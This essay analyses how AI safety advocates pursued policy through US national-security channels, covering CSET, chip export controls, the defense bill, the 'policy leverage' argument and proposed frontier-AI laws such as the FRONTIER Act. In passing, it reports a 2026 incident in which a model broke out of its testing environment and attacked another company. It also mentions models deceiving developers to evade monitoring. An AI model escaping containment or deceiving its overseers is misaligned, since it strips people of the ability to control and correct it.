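# Pursuing AI safety through national-security institutions: the case from policy leverage

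## How AI safety advocates came to work with national-security agencies

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence systems, including accidents, misuse and loss of human control. From about 2019, some people who did or funded this work began to pursue it through US national-security institutions. They wrote about computer chips for defense and foreign-policy officials, took jobs in the White House, and backed limits on what firms could sell to China. Some of them also pressed for government testing of AI models and for AI clauses in Congress's annual defense bill.

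The advocates never formed a single organization, and their goals differed. Some were researchers who study how AI systems fail. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, mostly wanted officials to understand the technology and have good advisers when making decisions. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has made more specific requests. Its head of national security policy, Tarun Chhabra, said in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that the company stresses limits on chip exports because it sees hardware as America's advantage for the next several years. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in these limits. As Khawam notes in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (2026), American AI developers compete with Chinese firms that would gain from American chips. Many of the officials the advocates worked with had no particular interest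 in AI safety and wanted to keep China's army and chip industry behind.

### Safety, security and securitization

AI security, which means protecting a state, its systems and its AI models from hostile actors, is a narrower aim than AI safety. If a model wipes a hospital's records because it misread an instruction, that is a safety failure but not a security failure, because no hostile actor was involved. An example of a security failure is a foreign intelligence service stealing a model that works perfectly. Misuse falls under both fields, since a criminal who plans a cyberattack with a chatbot is a hostile actor and also a source of the serious harm that safety researchers worry about. This overlap is a large part of why safety advocates and national-security agencies could work together.

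Securitization is the process by which political actors persuade an audience to treat an issue as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures. The term applies whether or not the threat is real.

In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) looked for securitization in twenty-five American texts from government, technical organizations and the press. They found two vocabularies in the government documents, one for naming an adversary and calling for urgent action, the other for discussing diffuse risks, monitoring and regulation. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mostly uses the second. The sample is small and they chose the texts by their own judgement, so the study is more useful for describing the two vocabularies than for measuring how common each one is. Most of the safety advocates started out talking about diffuse risks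 and regulation, while the agencies they approached were more used to talking about adversaries and urgent action.

### A think tank for security officials

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, began with a five-year grant of $55 million that Open Philanthropy recommended in January 2019. Muehlhauser (2019) announced the support on 28 February in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*. CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the research organization of the US intelligence community, and sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created in 2018. The founding team included William Hannas, who came from the CIA, Michael Sulmeyer, who had worked on cyber policy at the Pentagon, and Helen Toner, who had advised on AI policy at Open Philanthropy.

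In *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019), Open Philanthropy, the center's funder, agreed with Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, that security officials paid too much attention to technological superiority. Superiority does not prevent accidents or address what Danzig called emergent effects, which can't be foreseen by examining any single part of a system. Open Philanthropy's examples of these effects were arms races and the temptation to strike first. It thought that some of the most important risks from advanced AI were accidents and emergent effects, and that pursuing superiority single-mindedly could make them much worse. It therefore wanted to put careful people close to the officials who would eventually make the decisions.

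The funder worried that it might be too early for anyone to give useful advice on such a speculative subject. It also worried that, by drawing attention to AI as a security matter, CSET might prompt heavy government involvement, especially regulation, before anyone knew how to do it well. Its concern about this second risk suggests that it did not want more government action regardless of the consequences.

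CSET's funding grew anyway. The Hewlett Foundation added $2 million for work on AI and cybersecurity in November 2019 (Hewlett Foundation, *Georgetown University*, 2019), and Open Philanthropy made two further grants in 2021, of $8 million and $38.9 million. CSET reported total funding of more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025. By then it had over 50 full-time staff and had produced more than 120 reports, and it listed former employees at the National Security Council, the White House science office and Congress. Preparing people for government posts had been one of its stated goals from the start.

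### What an export licence is

CSET's best-known work concerned export controls, which are rules that require a government licence before a listed good, software or technology goes to a foreign country or person. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces most American export controls. It mainly deals with items that have both civilian and military uses, known as "dual-use" items, such as advanced chips.

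A licence is permission for a particular export. Under the procedure described in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2021), Commerce must act on an exporter's application within nine days, for instance by granting it, announcing a denial or referring it to other departments. State, Defense and Energy all have the right to review it. A reviewing department has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and if it doesn't respond, it is treated as having no objection. Disagreements go through two committees to a board of cabinet secretaries, and then to the president. For some goods and destinations, BIS starts from a "presumption of denial", which some lawyers regard as a ban in practice (Congressional Research Service, *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips*, 2026).

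The Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce, including exports, and Congress has delegated part of that power to the president. For nearly 24 years before 2018, the main export-control statute was lapsed except for one ten-month renewal, and presidents otherwise kept the controls in force under emergency powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) a legal basis with no expiry date, and it became law as part of that year's defense bill, as the law firm Crowell & Moring recorded in *Plugging the Gaps on Transfers of US Sensitive Emerging Technology*.

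Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS can also claim jurisdiction over goods made anywhere in the world if American inputs or know-how went into making them. The first Trump administration used the rule in 2020 to stop the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from selling chips to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. BIS has much less power over domestic activity. Export law covers what leaves the country or reaches foreign nationals, and it gives BIS no general authority over how an American company trains or tests a model for American customers.

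### From Georgetown to the White House

In *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2021), Saif Khan, a research fellow at CSET, set out the center's case for using this power on chips. Making the most advanced chips takes more than a thousand steps across many countries. At several of those steps, which Khan called chokepoints, only firms in the United States or allied states sell what a factory needs. The most important chokepoints involved the machines that print circuits onto silicon with light. China was spending about $15 billion a year on subsidies for its chip industry but could still make only small amounts of 14-nanometre chips, six years behind the state of the art.

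Khan therefore proposed that the United States and its allies refuse to sell China chipmaking machines, so that it would have to keep importing its best chips. The exporting countries could then withhold chips from particular users and uses, such as nuclear weapons design, military AI or mass surveillance. Khan also recommended that ordinary commercial chip sales to China continue, and that Washington avoid acting alone where other countries could supply the same goods. The brief refers to making sure that AI is developed safely, but the dangers in its summary are mostly things China might do.

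The idea of restricting China's chip supply did not originate with CSET. The Trump administration had already put Huawei on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, in 2019, and had pressed the Netherlands to withhold the most advanced machines made by ASML, a Dutch chip-equipment company. Chris McGuire, then at the national security commission on AI, recalled in The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) that those moves had shown that the legal tools were available. The commission recommended chip controls in a 750-page report to Congress in 2021. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the same publication that CSET and the commission were the two most influential outside institutions on the question. So the safety funders paid for one of the two main sources of analysis, but the political will came largely from elsewhere.

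By 2021 Matheny, Chhabra, Khan, McGuire and Ben Buchanan, another of CSET's founding team, had joined the Biden administration. CSET announced that Matheny would hold posts at the White House science office and the National Security Council, and that Chhabra would be senior director for technology and national security. Matheny brought Buchanan in under a law on staff exchanges, an arrangement some people call a conflict of interest, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Matheny had left by June 2022. Chhabra stayed, and several former officials described him to The Wire China as a key architect of what came next. He later moved to Anthropic, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Tarun Chhabra Bio* (2026).

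Work on controls for chipmaking machines had begun during the presidential transition. With the support of Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, the group extended the plan to AI chips, and Biden approved it by early 2022. The Wire China reports that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, was about to start full production of its powerful H100, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. It reports that slow talks with Japan and the Netherlands, whose firms make much of the chipmaking equipment, also put pressure on the timing. In August, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan and China responded with military exercises around the island, the administration privately told Nvidia that it would need licences for its best chips. On 16 September Sullivan said in a speech that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies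 like semiconductors.

BIS published the rules on 7 October 2022. They restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, items for supercomputers, and equipment for advanced chip factories, and they limited the help Americans could give such factories. CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* called them the most expansive export control action in decades. OpenAI released ChatGPT nearly eight weeks later, on 30 November 2022. When the rules came out, the belief that more compute (computing power, mostly from specialized chips) reliably yields better AI was common inside the leading laboratories but not widely accepted outside them, as Sebastian Mallaby points out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*. The timing is decent evidence that people who took advanced AI seriously had some influence on the decision.

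It is harder to tell how much AI safety concerns influenced the rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) justified them by citing China's weapons programmes, military decision-making and human rights abuses, and did not mention accidents or loss of control. The rules also went further than Khan's brief had advised, since they cut off commercial buyers from the best AI chips as well, and Washington acted before its allies had agreed. Sullivan's talk of the largest possible lead is in tension with Open Philanthropy's worry, three years earlier, about officials fixated on superiority.

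Toner, by then the interim head of CSET, said in a September 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin that there had been very little clarity or agreement about what the controls were for, and that hostility to China was one of the few things people in US policy could agree on. Officials could support the rules without saying what would count as success, which probably helped to hold the coalition together. Republicans in Congress welcomed the controls and asked for more.

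### Intelligence agencies and the defense bill

Intelligence agencies have limited formal power over private companies. They can collect information abroad and tell the Commerce Department that a buyer is a front for a foreign army. They can also warn a company about hackers, buy its products, or study its model if it agrees. They do not issue export licences, and the director of the CIA has a seat but no vote on the cabinet-level board that settles licensing disputes. The National Security Act of 1947 also denies the CIA police and subpoena powers. An AI company can normally refuse to show its model to an intelligence agency unless a contract or another law requires access. The Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, which began as the US AI Safety Institute and has since been renamed twice, is similarly limited.

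New legal duties have to come from Congress, which passes few big laws. The main exception is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets defense policy and authorizes defense spending, though separate bills provide the money. Thornberry (2021), in a Harvard law journal, contrasted congressional gridlock with the NDAA's record of becoming law in each of the previous 59 years, under majorities and presidents of both parties. By fiscal year 2025, the streak had reached 64 years.

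Habit and deadlines explain much of this. Many of the powers in the act expire at the end of the fiscal year and lapse if Congress does nothing. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) also credits a fixed routine. Each year, the House and Senate armed services committees each draft a bill, the chambers amend them, and negotiators merge the two into a final text that members can accept or reject but not amend. Members can therefore reject a measure in that text only by voting against the whole defense bill. They know this, and many use the bill as a vehicle for other policies, according to a companion Congressional Research Service *Defense Primer* (2025) on the act. The 2025 version was 794 pages long.

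The National Defense Authorization Act passes every year, but the vote can be close. The House approved its bill for fiscal year 2027 by 216 votes to 212 (Stassis, *House passes $1.15 trillion defense bill in near party-line vote*, 2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee had passed its own version by mid-October, when Cooper and Burke compared the two in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

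### Timeline, 2019 to 2026

The dates for chip policy from 2025 onward come from *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year in Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), by Khawam and the law firm Miller & Chevalier.

- **January 2019:** Open Philanthropy recommends the founding grant for CSET.
- **2020:** The Trump administration applies the foreign direct product rule to Huawei.
- **January 2021:** CSET publishes Khan's brief on chip supply chains.
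- **2021:** The national security commission on AI reports to Congress, and CSET alumni join the Biden administration.
- **7 October 2022:** BIS announces the first broad chip controls.
- **January 2023:** The Netherlands and Japan agree to follow.
- **October 2023:** BIS tightens the chip controls. Biden signs an executive order on AI.
- **November 2023:** The Commerce Department announces the US AI Safety Institute.
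- **15 January 2025:** BIS releases the AI Diffusion Rule.
- **April 2025:** The second Trump administration bans sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China.
- **June 2025:** The Commerce Department renames its testing institute for the first time.
- **July 2025:** The administration reverses the H20 ban.
- **December 2025:** President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell its H200 chip to China.
- **January 2026:** BIS changes its licensing rule for the H200. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passes the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2.
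- **22 July 2026:** The House passes its NDAA for fiscal year 2027.
- **October 2026:** The House bill and the Senate committee's version are both before Congress.

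## The argument from policy leverage

People who defend working through national-security institutions usually defend one piece of that work, such as a chip rule or a career in government. The whole case has no standard statement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, came close to giving one in June 2026. He wrote that when most policymakers and companies wanted to leave AI alone, many safety advocates, including Anthropic, had concentrated on transparency laws, export controls on chips and collecting data on AI's effects on jobs. He thought these measures were not enough, but they had seemed like the most anyone could get.

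Policy leverage is the power to change what companies or states do. A channel offers leverage if it comes with legal authority and enough politicians support using that authority. Together, remarks by Amodei and others form a six-step argument.

1. Reducing the risks of advanced AI takes binding authority. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, write that voluntary pauses by industry cannot stop governments from racing for military dominance.
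2. The security channels (export controls, government testing and the annual defense bill) had that authority. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memo, puts export controls near the top of its list of existing powers.
3. Both parties supported using these channels. Toner's remark to Wiblin about hostility to China as a rare point of agreement is evidence for this.
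4. Other channels lacked either authority or support. This is roughly what Amodei says about the years of laissez-faire.
5. Some aims of safety and security coincide. Varun Krovi of the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund, an advocacy group, told Tech Brew (2025) that chip export controls and federal support for American chip production would serve both, calling them "two sides of the same coin".
6. Therefore, effort in the security channels reduced risk more than the same effort would have elsewhere.

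Each of these people stated only part of the argument, and accepting one step doesn't commit anyone to the conclusion. The conclusion also doesn't follow from the first five steps alone. They imply that something useful could happen in the security channels, but not that the government needed safety advocates to make it happen, or that the downsides were acceptable.

### Authority and support

The first step is plausible but a little too strong. In *Locked Down* (August 2026), Anton Leicht describes American officials influencing the release of AI models without a specific law authorizing them to do so. They told developers that the government wanted to be involved, and the developers went along. OpenAI, for example, held back a series of models when officials asked it to. Leicht thinks the companies complied partly because they feared what the government would do if they refused and partly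 because their own products had begun to alarm them. So informal pressure can work, though it probably works better when the government has formal powers in reserve.

The Institute for Law & AI's memo is less encouraging on the second step than its ranking suggests. It examines whether the executive branch could, without new legislation, track and license the hardware for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), the creation of those models, and their release, and its short answer is no. Export controls generally didn't cover software that a developer had already published for anyone to download.

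The memo ranks the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, above export controls. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the act to make companies report how they trained and protected powerful models, and how the models performed when testers tried to make them misbehave. Another section of the act protects companies from antitrust suits over voluntary agreements that the president approves. The memo suggests that AI companies could use it to agree on a pace for larger training runs. Such an agreement is much closer to what safety researchers want from American developers than anything in the chip rules. But Republicans and some industry groups questioned whether the reporting requirement was legal, so the power with the greatest domestic reach lacked bipartisan support.

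Two of the memo's five most promising powers, conditions on federal funding and the Federal Trade Commission's consumer-protection powers, don't depend on security agencies. Since the law didn't rule these out, defenders of the fourth step have to explain why they were politically infeasible.

Hyperdimensional's essay *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership*, written just after the November 2024 election, blames the Biden administration for tying AI risk to too many other causes. It cites, for example, federal guidance advising companies to consult environmental groups and civil society about equity and the planet before using AI. According to the essay, this turned many Republicans against AI safety, and some wanted to abolish the US AI Safety Institute. It recommends "narrow and tactical alliances" on the largest risks.

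This is decent evidence that a focused agenda could win Republican votes, but weaker evidence that the focus had to be on security. The essay's own proposals are for the government to hire good technical staff and study major risks with the leading companies, and neither requires treating China as the problem.

### Where the aims coincide

*Superintelligence Strategy* has the most developed account of the fifth step. Dan Hendrycks, a prominent AI safety advocate, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who was then running Scale AI, a company with defense contracts. They name three threats to national security: rival states, terrorists, and AI systems that escape human control. If loss of control is a security threat, a large part of AI safety already belongs to national security, and advocates can raise it with security officials without changing the subject.

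Their nonproliferation argument treats AI like nuclear, chemical and biological technology, which can serve civilian purposes and also cause mass destruction. Governments have made weapons of mass destruction harder to get by controlling ingredients such as fissile material and by guarding sensitive information. Hendrycks and colleagues propose three similar measures for AI:

- Governments would keep track of advanced chips by monitoring shipments and inventories, and chips could carry features that reveal their location.
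- Developers would protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.
- AI companies would detect and block malicious requests, much as firms that make DNA to order can refuse to produce known pathogens.

The argument is strongest for terrorists and small pariah states, because every major power has an interest in keeping dangerous AI away from them. It gives less support to the chip rules of October 2022, which were aimed at China. Someone could accept everything Hendrycks and colleagues say about terrorists and still favour selling chips to ordinary Chinese companies. For great powers, Hendrycks and colleagues rely mainly on deterrence. They expect that rivals would sabotage a state that bid for AI dominance, using anything from cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres, and they call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

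Silicon Ranch's *Export Controls Are AI Safety* defends controls on China more directly. It argues that the spread of powerful AI increases existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. Because export controls slow that spread, the essay considers them a safety policy, regardless of why others support them. It replies to Zilan Qian, who had argued that American researchers damage safety work in China when they call export controls "AI safety".

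The reply concedes to Qian that the controls create winners and losers, that China hawks and protectionists back them for their own reasons, and that Americans shouldn't expect Chinese researchers to help. People may agree that powerful AI would be safer in fewer hands but disagree about whose. The reply still ranks controls combined with engagement above controls alone, and controls alone above engagement that depends on giving up the controls.

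Toner doubts that limiting AI to fewer developers is safer overall. She told Wiblin that a small number of developers might coordinate more easily and would be easier to regulate, but that small groups with great power have historically been very bad for everyone else. She doesn't favour spreading the technology as widely as possible either. If she is right, slowing the spread of AI reduces some risks and increases others, so Silicon Ranch's first premise needs to be qualified.

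Silicon Ranch also concedes that blocking China's frontier models has no clear safety benefit yet, because current models seem far from dangerous. It favours withholding the chips but letting Chinese companies rent computing power under some monitoring. The judgement about danger is hard to maintain after the summer of 2026, when, as Leicht recounts, an internal OpenAI model broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

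Amodei has a different reason to support the controls. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Jordan Schneider asked him how he could back them after years of warnings about an AI race. Amodei answered that two evenly matched countries would have every reason to keep pushing ahead, whereas a country with a two-year lead could spend six months of it making its systems safe. On this view, the controls provide time for safety work, but an export rule doesn't require any American company to use the time that way. An official who wants the largest possible lead can support the same rule and still oppose giving up part of that lead for safety.

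### A strong claim, a modest claim and a break-even point

The strong form of the argument is that the security channels were the best place for safety advocates to concentrate their efforts. The nearest published statement is from Hendrycks and colleagues, who call a national-security lens "the most effective framework" for AI's challenges, but their claim is about how to think about AI rather than where advocates should work. The modest form is only that some work in these channels was worth doing alongside state laws, technical research and talks with Chinese scientists. Silicon Ranch's preference for combining controls with engagement fits this form, as does Amodei's comment that the measures were not enough.

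Both versions depend on the same comparison:

**G > C + U**

G is the gain in enforceable policy that advocates caused. C is what they lost in other channels, including the good they could have done there with the same time and money. U is the harm done when officials use the powers in ways the advocates can't control. All three must be measured in the same unit, such as percentage points of risk.

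The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a chip rule would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2 percentage points if the government adopted and kept it. The rule has a 60% chance of adoption without a team of safety advocates and an 80% chance with one. The team can take credit only for the difference, so G is 20% of 2 points, or 0.4 percentage points.

The same team could instead have worked on a domestic testing law that would reduce risk by 3 points, raising its chance of passing from 5% to 10%. So C is 5% of 3 points, or 0.15. The team's security work also adds a 10% chance that officials misuse their new role in AI and increase the risk by 1 point, so U is 0.1. The losses total 0.25 points, which is less than the security work's expected benefit.

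To break even, the team has to raise the chance of adoption by 12.5 percentage points, since 12.5% of 2 points is 0.25. The table shows how easily the answer changes.

| Case | Chance of adoption without and with the team | Value of the rule | Gain | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 60%, 80% | 2 points | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| The rule was likelier anyway | 70%, 80% | 2 points | 0.20 | 0.25 |
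| Even chance of repeal before the rule does any good | 60%, 80% | 1 point | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| A second team joins the first | 80%, 85% | 2 points | 0.10 | 0.25 |

In the second and third cases, the team still reduces risk a little, but it would have done more good working on the testing law. In the last case, the first team was right to work on the chip rule, but the second team should have gone elsewhere, assuming its costs are the same. So the modest version can be true while the strong version is false. The first few people who understand AI may make a big difference to an agency that has none, but the fiftieth probably makes much less difference.

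Nobody can measure these quantities well. But two people who agree about the dangers of AI and the merits of a chip rule could disagree about the strategy just because one thinks the rule was 10 percentage points more likely to happen anyway.

### Access, influence and a muddled strategy

CSET is a useful test of how far advocates keep control. Toner told 80,000 Hours that she still thinks the case is solid for restricting chipmaking machines, which was the center's early focus. She judges any export control by what the buyer will do instead. Refusing to sell a country light bulbs is pointless, because it can buy them elsewhere. Controls on the most advanced chipmaking machines meet her standard, as do controls on chip-design software, which comes mostly from American firms.

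She thought the case for restricting the chips themselves was more complicated. By September 2025, in her view, the argument over chips had taken attention and resources away from the controls on machines, which the government had not implemented very well. Some of her colleagues were asking why the government had granted so many licences.

Toner believed that the strategy "has become muddled", in Wiblin's summary. She described three successive justifications for the chip controls. At first, officials talked about China's military and its human rights abuses. Observers soon noticed that a drone carries a much smaller chip than the ones in data centres, and that image or speech recognition doesn't need a giant computing cluster. Officials then said the aim was to stop China from building very advanced AI, which Toner thinks makes the most sense. Later David Sacks, the White House's AI and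 crypto czar, said that winning meant a larger share of the chip market, which would make selling chips to China a success.

Access, where officials hire you, invite you and read your reports, is different from influence, where the government does something it otherwise wouldn't have done. CSET clearly had access, and the government did restrict the machines it had studied. But CSET gained little say over how strictly officials enforced the controls or what they later decided the controls were for.

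Toner's history also supports the advocates on one point. The chip rules fitted their official justification rather badly but fitted the aim of slowing China's most advanced AI well. Like the rules' timing, this suggests that somebody who cared about advanced AI helped shape them. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the rules also cited weapons programmes, and weapons designers do use large supercomputers.

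The change in justifications shows that aims can coincide only temporarily. When the White House began to measure success by market share, the chip rules lost some of their political support, although the safety argument for them had not changed.

Safety advocates didn't all want the same thing either. In December 2024 the Carnegie Endowment (2024) described a "strategy of leverage" that would use American AI exports to bargain with other countries, and it counted promoters of international safety standards among the supporters. Advocates who hope to trade chips for safety commitments have to be willing to sell them, which isn't necessary for those who want to protect Amodei's two-year lead.

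### Would the government have acted anyway?

The most serious objection to the argument is that advocates may have changed very little. Before CSET published anything on chips, the first Trump administration had acted against ZTE and then Huawei, both Chinese telecommunications companies. Toner says China had assumed since at least 2015 that the United States would try to restrict its access to technology, and took these cases as confirmation. Hostility to China was so widespread in Washington that some further restrictions on its chip industry were likely even if no one had been worried about AI safety.

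It is less clear that the government would have restricted AI chips across the board in October 2022. The advocates most plausibly affected the timing and design of the rules. If they brought a rule forward by a year, they gained one year of its benefits. That could be a lot in a field that moves as fast as AI, but it is much less than the full value of the rule.

Defenders sometimes give advocates credit for the controls but no blame for antagonizing China. If the government would have imposed the controls anyway, advocates deserve little blame, but they also deserve little credit. Toner uses some of the reasoning about blame when she says that the controls on machines probably had only a small additional effect on relations, though she is less sure about the controls on chips.

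Critics also can't easily argue both that the advocates had no influence on the chip rules and that they were responsible for the damage the rules did. But whether or not they had influence, the advocates spent years on chip policy that they could have spent on other work, so if they changed nothing, the strategy failed even if it did no harm.

Advocates may also have had more influence over smaller measures than over the chip rules. Many powerful people wanted to restrict China, but a test for whether a model deceives its users, or a paragraph about loss of control in the defense bill, might have had no other sponsor.

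In a 2026 essay, Leicht offers a different defense. He argues that security agencies will take over much of AI policy anyway, so advocates should help shape how they do it. He calls this attitude "optimistic fatalism". He expects governments to insist on control once AI models can carry out serious cyberattacks or help create pathogens. He also thinks they can get it, because AI relies on large data centers, volatile investment and the government's goodwill. In his view, encryption software escaped government control in the 1990s because it had no such weak points.

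If he is right, advocates are no longer responsible for bringing the agencies in, and U becomes smaller. Advocates then only need to make the result better than what security officials would have built on their own, which is an easier test to pass. This is a reason to engage in 2026, but it doesn't justify choices made in 2019 or 2022, when the agencies' takeover was much less certain.

Leicht had himself argued the opposite in March 2025. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, he wrote that the takeover was not inevitable and that people were helping to cause it by predicting it. He suggested that safety advocates looking for Republican support might be among them. He also warned that the takeover would be very hard to reverse, and that officials could dismiss outside experts by saying those experts hadn't seen the classified information. The incidents of 2026 are good reason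 for him to change his mind about where things are heading, but they don't show that his earlier account of how the takeover began was wrong.

In 2026 he advises that the security agencies share power with civilian agencies, Congress and independent testing organizations. He worries that safety advocates will otherwise be shut out when White House officials make decisions in the Situation Room. He also wants Congress to pass a basic AI law soon, even an imperfect one, because legislatures that wait for a crisis often give more power to the executive. His example is the PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed in a hurry after the attacks of September 2001.

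## Whether other channels were open

The case for the security channels depends on the claim that other channels lacked authority or support. That claim is close to true if it means that Congress passed almost nothing on AI outside the defense bill. But if it means that no other government had binding power over AI developers, it has been false since August 2025, when the European Union's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. A California law followed five months later.

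### Stand-alone bills in Congress

Congressional committees approve AI bills fairly often. On 31 July 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee advanced ten of them with bipartisan support. In *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024), the law firm Mintz rated their passage unlikely and guessed that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, would try to attach AI provisions to must-pass bills. That September the House Science Committee approved eleven more, as MacKenzie recorded in *In Pre-Election Push, Congress Sends AI Bills Through Committee*. One of these, on reporting AI incidents, died when that Congress ended in January 2025.

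Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, John Kennedy had a "kill switch" bill, Bernie Sanders had a proposal to ban superintelligence and Josh Hawley had a safety bill, but Stanciuc (2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*) found no timetable for a vote on any of them. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) judged that the only thing Congress might plausibly do before the midterm elections was pass a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs.

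Congress can pass an AI law on its own. In May 2025 it enacted the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. But voters already understood that harm and several of the largest technology companies supported the bill, while rules for frontier developers have neither advantage.

The most serious attempt at such rules was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft released on 4 June 2026 by two members of the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes its main bargain. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish how they assess and control catastrophic risks, with fines of up to $1 million a day. In return, states would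 lose the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate how people used them. The draft would also have written the Commerce Department's testing centre into law, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that some in the industry objected to the audits and data sharing. Safety groups objected to the preemption of state laws. Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake", and his group had already bought advertisements in Massachusetts to pressure Trahan. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to loss of control but thought it offered too little to justify overriding the states. So part of the support this channel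 lacked was from safety advocates. They may have been right to withhold it, since they had state laws to lose, but their opposition makes it harder to put all the blame on an indifferent Congress.

### What the FRONTIER Act would do

Rep. Jay Obernolte, Rep. Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. The six sponsors were evenly split between Republicans and Democrats. The timing helped them, because an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week, as the Indiana Republican Erin Houchin pointed out in a statement published by Obernolte's office.

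The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House of Representatives bill, has three tiers of duties, each adding to the one below it. The thresholds and deadlines come from the bill's text.

- **Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations** would publish a report on each new model. It would tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Such incidents include theft of the model's weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring.
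- **Large developers**, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also publish a safety framework, register with Commerce and pay for an independent audit every year.
- **Very large developers**, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also hire a licensed verification organization. It would see unredacted records and report at least every six months on whether the company's precautions were good enough.

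The annual audit checks whether a company followed its own framework. The verification organization has the harder job of deciding whether the framework is adequate. The bill defines a framework as adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but nobody has a reliable method for that calculation. An assessor who found a model imminently dangerous would have 72 hours to alert the secretary of commerce.

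The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90, renewable if the secretary made a new finding of danger. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), no other federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would therefore give a civilian department the domestic power that export controls lack and prevent the security agencies from exercising a similar power themselves.

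*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts that the Commerce office in charge of implementing the bill would be unprepared and underpowered. It also notes that the office could raise the bill's compute threshold but not lower it, so if developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less compute, the office couldn't extend the threshold to cover them.

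The bill went to two House committees the day it was introduced. One cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, hoped for a committee vote in September and wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the referral as the latest action. Neither the bill nor the larger draft had become law by December 2026. Unless both chambers pass the bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

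### State laws and preemption

State legislatures pass far more AI law than Congress does. The Consumer Federation of America, which argues that industry exaggerates the burden of conflicting state rules, cites a database with 1,065 state AI bills active in 2025, of which 219 became law. Most of the 219 had little to do with catastrophic risk, but California and New York each passed a law that addresses it.

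California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report with each new model and notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of a critical safety incident within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from these larger developers. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks.

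New York's RAISE Act sets similar duties but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53 and cut the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

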